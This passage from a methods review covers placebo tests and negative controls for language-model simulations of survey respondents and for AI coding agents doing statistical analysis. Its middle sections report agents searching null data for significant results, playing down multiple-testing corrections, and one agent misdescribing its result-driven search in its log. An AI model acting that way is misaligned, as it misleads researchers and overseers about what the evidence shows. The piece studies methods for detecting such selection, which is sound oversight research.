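### Fixing more of the person in advance

The obvious remedy is to specify more of the person's traits before the treatment. Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about further traits in both arms, pick one of the answers at random and add it to the persona used in both arms of the next round. Drawing from both arms keeps either treatment alone from determining the person's traits. If the researcher in the invented example did this for political party, 52.5% of the personas in each arm would be Republicans. About 56% of each arm would then answer "high priority", and the false effect would disappear.

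They added traits two at a time, starting with region, income, education and marital status. In the immigration survey, these details at first increased the drift in several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Adding religion and attendance at services seemed to reduce it in many models. They then added answers to questions about the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, and the drift fell further before levelling off. The early increase resembles the result in the flu studies, where adjusting for recorded illnesses made the bias worse.

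The estimated treatment effects also changed during the early rounds and then settled. This supports the view that drift had distorted the first estimates, because adding traits should make little difference if the arms already contain the same people. In the book and film experiments, however, adding traits clearly reduced drift for Gemma 4 but hardly changed it for GPT-OSS.

The fall in the immigration survey may also overstate the improvement. Some of the added traits, such as views on welfare spending, nearly reveal the person's party. Adding them to the persona will make the two arms agree more about party even if traits nobody asked about still differ. As in the pneumonia study, a small final distance is weak evidence because the procedure adds traits until the distance is small. A researcher could get a better test by setting some negative controls aside until the persona is finished.

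More detail can also make the simulation less realistic. Gui and Toubia found that describing the customers' demographics improved the simulated demand curves without fully correcting them. Adding the price of a competing product makes the model give that price more weight than a shopper would, since the shopper might never have looked at it. Gui and Toubia instead recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price varies by design, which improved the results for every model they tested. Researchers normally hide the design from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answers the researcher wants, and a model told about the experiment could conceivably give those answers too.

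Another difficulty is that many people have no preference to specify. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, varied whether a persona liked risk and asked it to choose between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. Liking risk should not affect the colour chosen once the persona's taste in colours is fixed. They tested five models on 477 invented decision problems and counted a problem as drifting if the distance exceeded 0.15.

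For personas with a stated preference, at most 3.6% of the problems drifted. For personas explicitly described as having no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% drifted, depending on the model. If a person has no preference, her choices between the colours should not depend on whether she likes risk, even if they are not split evenly.

This drift can distort the effect that researchers want to measure. Ren and colleagues offered the personas a volatile investment fund and a stable one, and measured how much a liking for risk increased their chance of choosing the volatile one. The prompt said that the brochures' colours were random and that the person didn't care about colour. The effect averaged 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund a muted one, but 69.5 when the researchers swapped the colours. Three of the five models accounted for the gap.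 Asking the models about the persona would not have revealed the problem in two of these three, which correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the person had no colour preference.

### Controls that are too weak or too close to the treatment

Negative controls in a simulation can fail for the same reasons as in epidemiology. In the book experiment, race and citizenship barely differed between the arms for some models, but the estimated effect kept changing as Lin and colleagues added traits. The model was probably changing something more relevant that race doesn't track well, such as how much the person enjoyed reading. Insect stings are a poor sign of frailty in the same way.

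A control closer to the topic is more likely to detect the drift, but the treatment may affect it directly. Lin and colleagues also asked whether the simulated user had heard of the book before, and the answers differed more between the arms. But the user had just had a conversation about that book, which could itself have influenced the answer.

The immigration survey has a similar weakness. Its negative controls include five other political questions, one of them about how much of a priority terrorism should be. A real person who has just read a statement about national security might well give terrorism a higher priority. A difference on that question could therefore be a genuine effect of the statement, unlike a difference in race.

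Refusals can also hide drift. In some experiments, GPT-OSS often declined to answer personal questions, and the researchers recorded these replies as "unknown". If nearly every reply in both arms is "unknown", the distance will be close to zero regardless of who the model is playing.

### A simulator that never responds

Gemini 3 Flash had an odd result in the immigration survey, where its estimated effect started close to zero and settled at zero as the personas became more detailed. Lin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Google trains the model to stay neutral on sensitive political topics. A simulator whose answers don't depend on the treatment would show no drift either, so it would pass every negative control.

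It could even do well in a comparison with real experiments, because many real treatments have little effect. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, measured how well by adding a competitor that always predicts an effect of zero. They count a prediction as a match if an equivalence test puts it within a chosen margin of the human effect. The constant zero then matches whenever:

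size of human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin

Nobody has to run a model to calculate this, since it depends only on the human experiment. Suppose the margin is 0.20 standard deviations of the outcome, and a simulator predicts an effect of 0.14 with a standard error of 0.02. In three invented experiments, the two competitors would do as follows:

| Human effect | Standard error | Constant zero | Simulator |
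|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Match | Match |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | No match | Match |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | No match | No match |

In the top row, the simulator counts as a match even though its estimate is almost three times the human effect, and a baseline with no information also counts as a match. In the bottom row, the human result is so imprecise that even a perfect simulator would fail. Only the middle row can distinguish a simulator that responds from one that doesn't.

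Shao and colleagues applied this to the archive of 70 survey experiments, using 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had predicted an effect. At a margin of 0.20, GPT-4 matched 58 of the human results and a constant prediction of zero matched 72. Of GPT-4's 58 matches, 42 (72%) were also matched by the constant zero. A simulator that reproduced every human result, apart from random error as large as GPT-4's, would still share about half of its matches with the constant zero.

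They also calculated that a simulator with no response to the treatment, but with GPT-4's random error, would match about 61 comparisons, three more than GPT-4 did. The number of matches therefore provides no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments.

The other 16 matches provide such evidence. They are comparisons where the constant zero fails, and a simulator that did not respond would be expected to match only 1.6 of them. GPT-4's predictions also had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects across the 156 comparisons, so it often distinguished larger effects from smaller ones, but it exaggerated their size. When Shao and colleagues scaled its predictions down by an amount chosen using the other experiments, its matches rose from 58 to 76, including 22 where zero fails.

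Another common score counts how often the simulation and the human experiment agree on whether an effect is statistically significant. The constant zero is never significant, so it agrees with the 93 of the 156 human results that were not significant. GPT-4 agreed with 91 or 110, depending on how the researchers calculated its standard errors.

A narrower margin would make it harder for a constant zero to match, but the human data are often too imprecise to use one. At a margin of 0.10, 63% of the comparisons would be impossible for any independent simulation to match, however accurate. A human experiment with two equal groups needs more than about 540 people per group for a match to be possible at that margin, compared with 136 at a margin of 0.20.

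### Positive controls for simulated people

Shao and colleagues found a similar result with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in a study they planned in advance. They simulated a survey in which 4,003 Americans answered questions about climate change. Some of them learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The researchers built a persona from each respondent's earlier answers and had the model answer both versions of the survey as that persona.

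The message raised people's intentions to speak up about the climate by only 0.007 standard deviations. Claude's estimate was 0.028, which counted as a match at a margin of 0.10. Estimates from two other models, Qwen and Gemma, also matched despite having the opposite sign, and a constant estimate of zero would have matched too.

The same message did change people's beliefs about social norms, by 0.351 standard deviations on an index of six questions. Claude's answers shifted by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Shao and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it does not show how often such failures occur, but it does reveal a weakness that could not be seen from the match on intentions.

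Claude passed a preregistered test of direction. People who had most underestimated public support for climate action should revise their beliefs most when they learn the true figure. Each extra standard deviation of overestimation reduced the upward revision by 0.182 in the human data and by 0.162 in Claude's answers. A simulator that never responded would show no such pattern. Claude's responses therefore varied between personas much as people's responses varied, but their average was far too small.

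A negative control needs to be paired with a positive control, which here is a treatment known to affect the outcome in people. The language model should reproduce that effect at roughly the right size without changing the simulated people's unrelated traits.

Ren and colleagues reduced drift in their models' choices, but they also weakened the intended response, and a check of the phone-case choices alone would have missed this. They blocked some of the connections that carried the persona's attitude to risk into the comparison of options. When they blocked a fifth of the relevant components, the average drift in unrelated choices fell from 0.33 to 0.10, but the effect of risk preference on risky choices also fell, to about half its original size. When they blocked all of these components, only 3% of that effect remained.

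A positive control can also show that a simulation leaves too little room for an effect. Shao and colleagues recreated an experiment in which groups of five discussed a problem involving 30 facts. In the human groups, an AI facilitator increased the number of facts mentioned by 2.9. Claude's simulated groups mentioned 27.2 facts on average without the facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.8, and their estimated gain was 1.0. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because the simulated groups already shared most of the facts, rather than because they respond less to a facilitator.

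### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often have no experiment to compare a simulation with, so they check whether its answers look like those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether passing this check predicts accurate estimates of treatment effects. It uses a climate experiment in which 59,508 participants in 62 countries received one of 11 treatments or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a tedious task in return for planted trees.

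A simulator can predict average responses accurately and still get a treatment's effect wrong, or the reverse. Suppose average belief is 70 out of 100 without a treatment and 73 with it. A simulator that always answers 70 is within three points of the average in both arms but misses the whole effect. One that answers 60 and 63 is ten points too low in both arms but gets the effect exactly right.

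Li and Ji compared the language models with two regression models trained on human answers:

| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regression models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were only about 7% worse on individual answers, but their errors on treatment effects were 2.1 times as large. The realism of the answers also didn't show where the effect estimates could be trusted, since the rank correlation across countries between the error in the answers and the error in the effects was only 0.10.

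Choosing a prompt for its realism could make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts using only people who had received no treatment, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included the answers of six similar people, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku on tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that took the model through a theory of how values lead to action reduced the error in eight of the nine, but a researcher looking for realism would not consistently have chosen it. Advani and colleagues had the same problem when they ranked methods on fake trainees.

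In Nakajima's *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), sixteen GPT-4.1 personas played a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Their average cooperation was within a broad human range in three of four versions. Making the game likely to continue for longer raised cooperation by an estimated 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 17-point decrease to a 33-point increase. That interval is too wide for the estimate to be useful, even though the personas passed most of the realism checks.

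Li and Ji found the same weak link between realistic answers and accurate effect estimates in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. All three experiments concern the climate and used small, inexpensive language models that newer ones have since surpassed. More capable models may estimate effects better, but a researcher would need experimental results to find out, because realistic answers do not show that the estimated effects are accurate.

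The largest errors were for tree planting, the only outcome that required people to do something. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, and the prompt based on values raised the model's correlation to 0.75. The model's answers seem to greatly overstate how much people act on their beliefs.

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the treatments to remove or reverse their persuasive message. GPT-4o-mini's estimates for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the direction of the new text, but its estimates for tree planting followed no consistent pattern. A positive control that checked only beliefs could therefore have passed even though the estimates for behaviour were unreliable.

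## AI agents that analyse data containing no effect

A researcher who runs a placebo test also decides whether to report it. A failed test makes a paper harder to publish, so she has a reason to omit the result or try other placebo years and outcomes until a test passes.

Suppose the economist could run eight independent placebo tests, each with a size of 0.05 and a power of 0.3. If she picks three in advance and all three pass, the probability that her design is sound rises from 50% to 71%. If she runs all eight and reports three that passed, the probability stays at about 50%, because a flawed design passes at least three of eight such tests 99% of the time.

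### Missing failures in economics journals

Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, looked for signs that failed tests went unreported. If the true effect is zero in every placebo test, 5% of the tests should still be significant by chance, and 2.5% should be significant in the same direction as the paper's main result. A lower rate among published tests suggests that some failed tests were not reported.

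The researchers fixed their analysis plan before collecting the main data. A search of 11 leading journals from 2009 to 2021 found 540 papers that used the term "placebo test", of which 377 qualified. A paper qualified only if its authors expected no effect and treated a null result as support for their design, which excluded rankings like the one for California. The median paper reported eight placebo tests.

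On average, 1.29% of a paper's placebo tests were significant in the same direction as the main result (95% interval 0.86% to 1.73%), about half the expected 2.5%. Another 1.82% were significant in the opposite direction, which is compatible with 2.5%. In total, 3.10% were significant instead of the expected 5%. The real shortfall is probably larger, because some of the designs must have been flawed, and flawed designs fail placebo tests more often. At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that the placebo tests supported their design.

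Dreber and colleagues can't tell whether authors left out failed placebo tests or journals rejected the papers that contained them. A published pass is weak evidence if authors hide failures. If journals reject whole papers instead, the remaining papers report all their tests and each pass keeps its usual value, although the published studies are then a filtered set, like those that survive a trend test. Registering placebo tests in advance would help with hidden failures, but in observational research it is hard to verify that the researcher had not already seen the data.

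### A placebo test of the analyst

Researchers can search for a main result in the same way, by trying many analyses and reporting one that is significant. An overseer can't easily measure how much a human analyst does this, because she remembers her earlier analyses and can't start afresh. A coding agent can, so the overseer can give it data that contain no effect and see what it reports.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them assigned to the programme at random, and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured after six and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers told an AI agent to use a standard regression but let it choose the outcome, the date, the control variables and any subgroup. They told it that a team needed one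 "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

| Agent | Datasets in which it reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

An analyst who chose one regression in advance would have found an effect about 5% of the time. An analyst who tested each of the 18 outcomes once would have found at least one effect about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. The rates above 60% in the table therefore require a wider search.

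Bertrand and colleagues used fake laws to test a formula. They applied the same regression to every law and found that its standard errors were too small. In Luna's case the formula was sound. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new datasets with no effect. The programs gave a significant result 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, so an overseer who reran only the final program on a placebo would have passed it. The fault was in how the agent had chosen the program, which only a test that repeats the choice can detect. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes an analyst who fails to find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion.

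Gunsilius and colleagues found the same result with real data from three published experiments, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping. They shuffled who had received the treatment in the first two and invented a treatment for the third. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets.

Testing an agent on many null datasets has far more power than most placebo tests on a single study. Suppose an overseer gives an agent 20 null datasets and fails it if it reports a significant finding in four or more. An agent with a false-positive rate of 5% would fail less than 2% of the time, and an agent with Opus's rate of 54% would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

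### How much the request matters

These rates come from an agent that was asked for a compelling finding. If the team had specified the outcome, sample and regression in advance, the agent would have had nothing to select, and the rate should have been close to 5%.

Telling an agent what to believe can affect its results very differently from asking it for something compelling. Miao, Pritchard and Zou had found that agents with pro- or anti-immigration personas reported results that suited their persona. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 37 agents found a significant effect in their persona's direction. No agents using Sonnet 5.5 or Luna did, yet Luna reported an effect in 98% of the null trials. The two exercises used different data, so the comparison is loose, but an overseer who had tested Luna only with political personas would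 have missed this problem.

### Replaying the agent

An overseer who knows that an agent selects its results still has to decide how to interpret a particular p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value by measuring how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result.

Suppose the economist gives an agent her minimum-wage data, and it reports that employment fell among teenagers, with a p-value of 0.03. It could have reported on adults instead. She draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's program on each, which is cheap. She then sorts them into those where the teenage result has a p-value of 0.03 or less and those where it doesn't. Next she resets the agent, so that it remembers nothing, and gives it the original request with a subsample from one pile or the other. Each new run settles on its own analysis, and she records whether it matches the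 first one. The correction is:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × multiplier

multiplier = how often the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the one reported ÷ how often it chooses the analysis overall

Say that the agent chooses the teenage analysis in 40% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of the others. If the policy had no effect, 3% of datasets would be favourable by chance, so 1,000 datasets would divide like this:

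| | Datasets | Agent reports on teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of 0.03 or less | 30 | 12 |
| p-value above 0.03 | 970 | 97 |
| All | 1,000 | 109 |

The multiplier is 0.40 ÷ 0.109, or 3.7, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.11. The correction is needed because a reader sees the teenage result only in the 109 cases where the agent reports it, and in 12 of those in the table, or 11%, the p-value is 0.03 or less. If the agent had chosen the teenage analysis equally often in both piles, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03.

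She takes only the two rates, 40% and 10%, from the replays. The 3% comes from the definition of a p-value, because her real subsamples may contain a true effect and so may be favourable more than 3% of the time. She also has to draw the subsamples without repeating anyone, because agents notice oddities such as duplicate participants or a codebook with the wrong sample size, and may change their analysis in response.

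The correction reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% on the three published experiments. Luna chose its original analysis again in about 10% of the favourable replays but only 0.3% of the others. The median multiplier was 19 in the cases where Gunsilius and colleagues could calculate one.

The correction somewhat reduces statistical power. When a true effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment was added to the data, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time and the corrected test 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The correction also requires many replays, with 640 for each dataset in the first result.

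### What the correction assumes

The agent's selection has to be stable, meaning that the multiplier measured on small subsamples must be about right, or too large, for the full dataset. This can fail when something else in the data affects what the agent selects. Suppose the programme had a true effect on debt, three standard errors from zero in the full data. In a tenth of the data, the effect would average only about one standard error, too little for the agent to notice. The agent's choices on the subsamples would then be a poor guide to its choice on the full data, and more replays would not help.

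The correction also requires the agent to choose the same analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials, no replay matched the original, so Gunsilius and colleagues had no corrected estimate and counted the result as not significant. Replays are less likely to match when the request is vague.

A further assumption is that agents accurately report what they ran and correctly judge whether two analyses match. This is awkward if the overseer is worried that the agent may misreport its work. Gunsilius and colleagues, who call the assumption "trust your agent", suggest having a stronger model review a weaker model's matches, and did this in one of their applications.

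The method corrects only for selection. It assumes that the p-value would have been right if someone had chosen the analysis in advance. If a difference-in-differences estimate has diverging trends or standard errors that are too small, it will still have those faults after the correction. The method also does not account for a researcher who reads the first answer and rewrites her request.

### Two published datasets

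For their first application, Gunsilius and colleagues used surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries. Writing as a pro-immigration think tank, they asked Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. Luna tried six outcomes, all with negative estimates, and picked support for helping the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In its log, Luna described the search as a check on breadth that did not depend on the results.

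The replays did not match this description. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 others, which gives a multiplier of 2.42. The p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030 and stayed below 0.05 even after allowing for the limited number of replays. An agent can therefore select its result and still report one that chance alone would rarely produce.

The second application used Card and Krueger's data on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding that a difference-in-differences design could justify. Luna reported that the wage increase had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose this analysis in 12.6% of the favourable replays and 7.2% of the others. Multiplying the p-value by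 1.72 gave a corrected value of 0.043. The upper limit of the corrected value was 0.052, so the effect was no longer significant under the cautious version of the test.

Reviewing each analysis separately would not have exposed the selection. Two AI reviewers considered up to 99.5% of the replays' analyses methodologically sound. But across thousands of replays, Luna was at least twice as likely to use a given measure of employment when that measure produced the most significant result.

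Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same task. It declined to lead with the most significant result, giving as its reason that it had looked at about 30 results and the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence. It sometimes recognised the famous dataset, but the multiplier was still only 1.01 when the data were disguised. The same model reported an effect in 74% of the null trials, so its good behaviour on one task did not carry over to another.

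### Corrections that the agents made themselves

Agents often adjusted for having run many tests. The usual adjustments raise the p-value more when more tests have been run. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its best p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053.

Sol's count of tests depends on the data, and ranged from 6 to 194 across subsamples of the restaurants. A valid adjustment has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had been different, and the replays produced 129 different ones. Sol's list of 26 was therefore too short to guarantee a valid adjustment, although adjusting for those 26 was enough to eliminate the finding.

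The agents' reports also rarely featured the adjustments prominently. In the null trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all of their significant findings, and Luna adjusted 58%, but no agent ever gave the adjusted p-value as its headline result. Depending on the agent, 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings mentioned it in their opening, and 31% to 85% opened without any concrete reason for doubt.

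### The same estimates and a different verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, distinguish the estimates an agent produces from the conclusion it draws from them. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5, and compared the results with those of human teams who had analysed the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times from scratch.

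When the request was neutral, the agents' estimates were close to those of the human teams on most outcomes, although both agents' estimates differed from the teams' on a combined index of welfare support. Claude Code ran about 53 regressions per attempt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Most estimates were compatible with zero. In two of its 20 attempts, Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex reached that conclusion in three of 20 attempts, as did eight of the 72 human teams.

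Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Neutral request | Confirmatory request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly below zero | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that support the hypothesis | 10% | 90% |
| Codex: estimates significantly below zero | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that support the hypothesis | 15% | 25% |

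Claude Code's verdicts reversed, although its estimates changed no more than they might have by chance. Comparing only the coefficients would have missed the effect of the instruction.

This is compatible with the null trials, where the agents' numbers were the problem, because Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one result an agent put forward, while Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the regressions an agent ran. A typical neutral run had 53 regressions, 18.7% of them significantly negative, so it already contained about ten results that favoured the hypothesis. Claude Code could comply without producing new estimates, by relying on different ones.

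Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. In the neutral condition, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory request, eight of 20 plans included one, and at least ten of the 12 without a rule led to a finding of support.

Their counts suggest this is only a small part of the explanation. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight plans that stated a rule must also have ended in support, whereas none of the 11 such plans under the neutral request did. Some of the runs that stated a rule and still ended in support had loosened their rule or chosen an easier one. A rule offers little protection if the agent writes it after reading what the user hopes to find. The overseer would have to set the rule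 before the analysis and apply it herself.

The evidence on verdicts is narrower than the evidence on selection, because it comes from one dataset and mostly from one agent, which was following an explicit instruction. The experiment shows that the verdict depended on the request, but it can't show which verdict was right because nobody knows the true effect of immigration here.

### Which step each check can reach

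An agent chooses the data and analysis, calculates an estimate, and reaches a verdict. The checks differ in which of these steps they can test.

| Check | Choice of data and analysis | Estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's final program on placebo data | No | Yes | No |
| Give the agent null data and the original request | Yes | Yes | Only if the overseer reads the conclusion |
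| Replay the agent on subsamples of the real data | Yes | No | No |
| Change the request and compare the answers | Yes | No | Yes |

Even a "yes" is limited evidence, because the null trials assigned the treatment at random. Like tests that use randomly assigned fake laws, they can't show whether an agent would choose a badly biased comparison group for a real policy.

None of these checks covers what happened before the agent started. If the economist tried four datasets and put only the most promising one in the folder, the p-value would be too small even if the agent behaved perfectly in every replay.

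## Placebo questions for an AI asked what would have happened

When a model answers from memory, an overseer can test it only by asking more questions. Suppose that in January 2018 a region began paying employers to hire people who had been out of work for over a year, and that unemployment there was 5.2% in 2019. The overseer asks an AI how the reform changed that figure, and it answers that the reform lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. This implies that unemployment would have been 6.0% without the reform, a number nobody can look up.

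### Writing the questions

She can write four kinds of control question:

| Question | True answer | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same question about a region that had no reform | 0 | Mistaking ordinary ups and downs for an effect |
| The same question about the same region, with the reform moved to 2014 | 0 | Mistaking an existing trend for an effect |
| The reform's effect on export orders at the region's factories | Close to 0 | Crediting the reform with a local boom |
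| The effect of a job programme that a randomised trial has measured | Known, and not 0 | Answering close to zero whatever the question |

The last kind is a positive control, in case the AI behaves like the simulator that never responds.

She has to word the question carefully. If she asks how a hiring subsidy changed unemployment in a region that never had one, the AI can answer zero because there was no subsidy. That answer is correct, but it doesn't show how the AI arrived at minus 0.8. She could instead replace the regions' names with numbers, describe each region's economy in the same format, and say each time that a subsidy began in January 2018. Or she could ask what unemployment would have been in 2019 without a subsidy. In a region that had none, the right answer is the actual figure, so any difference between the AI's answer and that figure is error.

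She should also pick regions that had no reform but had a year as bad as the one before the real reform. Suppose governments tend to introduce hiring subsidies after a bad year, when unemployment would have fallen by 0.6 points anyway. An AI that ignored such recoveries would do well on regions picked at random and badly on the region that had the reform, for the same reason that randomly assigned fake laws can't reveal selection.

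Questions with known, nonzero answers are the hardest to find, because few reforms have been tested in a randomised trial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses questions about the behaviour of language models, where a researcher can run both versions. Each question is whether a particular edit to a prompt changes the rate of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The answer counts as yes if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more, and as no if it moved it by 15 or less. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The edits that had little or no effect are plausible too, because an investigator had thought them worth trying.

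An overseer could produce many such questions whose answers have never been published. But an AI that predicts the effects of prompt edits well may still predict effects in labour markets poorly, so she would also want some questions about real job programmes.

### Earlier tests where the answer was "no effect"

When researchers asked language models about treatments with no apparent effect, the models often reported one. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment, and asked three models from 2024 to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The median ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini answered zero about a fifth of the time, and GPT-4o mini never did.

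These models are now old, and the scale exaggerates the problem because it has no negative values, so a model that merely avoids extreme answers will appear to have found an effect. Some of the treatments were also real, such as paracetamol for fever, and a doctor would rate those highly whatever the list showed. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings were no lower for invented treatments.

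Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) came closer to the overseer's question in *EconCausal*. They gave 19 models the setting of a published study, a treatment and an outcome, and asked whether the study had found a positive effect, a negative effect, no effect or a mixed result. On the economics questions, the models on average correctly identified 80% of the positive findings, 66% of the negative ones and only 18% of the null ones. In finance, they correctly identified 10% of the null findings.

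A null finding here means the study's main estimate was not statistically significant, so some of these treatments may have had real effects that the study had too little data to detect. Most findings in the journals are also positive or negative, so "no effect" is a poor guess. Still, an AI that has learned to expect an effect whenever someone asks about one could easily do badly on placebo questions. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and offered GPT-4o the answer "unknown", it chose that answer less than 10% of the time.

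### Reading 40 answers

Suppose the overseer asks about 40 regions without a reform, and three of the answers are at least 0.8 points from zero in either direction. She can rank the real answer among them, as Abadie and colleagues ranked California:

p-value = (3 + 1) ÷ (40 + 1) = 4/41, or about 0.10

That is weak evidence of an effect, even if the AI's errors on the 41 questions are exchangeable. The export question can't be included in this ranking because its answers are in different units.

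She may also want to know how often the AI reports an effect where there is none. Say that she decided beforehand to count any placebo answer of 0.5 points or more as a false effect, and none of the 40 was that large. The true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − rate)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so rate = 7.2%

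She would need about 300 questions with no false effects to lower this limit to 1%. With three false effects in 40 questions, the limit would be about 18%.

The 7% limit holds only if the questions are independent. If she had asked about eight regions at five dates each, and the AI tended to be either right about a region at all five dates or wrong at all five, the 40 answers would provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones, and the limit would be 31%. Either limit also applies only to questions like the ones she asked. Forty clean answers about large, well-documented regions provide little evidence about the AI's accuracy on a small one with an unusual economy.

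How strict the test should be depends on where she puts the burden of proof. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) designs a test for algorithms such as those that score university applicants. It checks whether the algorithm predicts a legitimate outcome better than one it should not be predicting, such as the applicant's gender or race. As in an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the algorithm is flawed, and the algorithm passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats a result like the one for race as inconclusive, because a sound algorithm can also fail to pass.

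An overseer who followed this approach might require evidence that the false-effect rate is below 10%. Forty answers without a false effect would be enough. If one of the 40 had a false effect, the upper limit on the rate would be 11% and the requirement would not be met, although a single mistake hardly shows that the rate is above 10%.

### Does the answer depend on the wording?

The AI might have said minus 0.3 if the overseer had phrased her question differently. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an apparent effect can come from wording alone. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it should not matter. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone. The difference is well within chance,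 so what looks like gender bias could be sensitivity to wording.

The paraphrases have to alter about as much text as the swap does. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, a model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrasing altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%.

Repeating the same question is not a sufficient check either. Yang and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same. Changing a patient's gender or style of speech had more effect than this variation in 14 of 24 comparisons, but in 12 of those 14 it had not detectably more effect than a paraphrase.

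They also ran controls on their method. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models they tested changed 87% and 96% of their answers. Adding a year to the patient's age hardly affected the answers to the same question. So the paraphrase baseline at least doesn't hide a large effect.

Comparing gender swaps with paraphrases can hide a small effect of gender. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer 7.4% of the time after the gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a statistically significant difference. Some paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, which sets the baseline too high. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. If paraphrases made diagnoses more serious as often as less serious, while changing "he" to "she" always made them less serious, the two rates could be equal even though only the gender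 swap revealed a bias.

Yang and colleagues had a model decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender in a biography changed the model's choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing it did. But the model's underlying scores shifted consistently against "professor" when a man's biography was rewritten as a woman's.

For the unemployment question, the overseer could ask in 20 different wordings and average the answers. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their average has a standard error of 0.11, so an average of minus 0.8 would be too far from zero to be explained by phrasing. She would also have to average 20 wordings of every placebo question, because otherwise the placebo answers would be noisier than the real one and the ranking would be unfair. Averaging would show only that the AI's answer is stable, since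 an AI that had mistaken the region's recovery for an effect of the reform could answer minus 0.8 to all 20 wordings.

### Does the AI use the same procedure for both questions?

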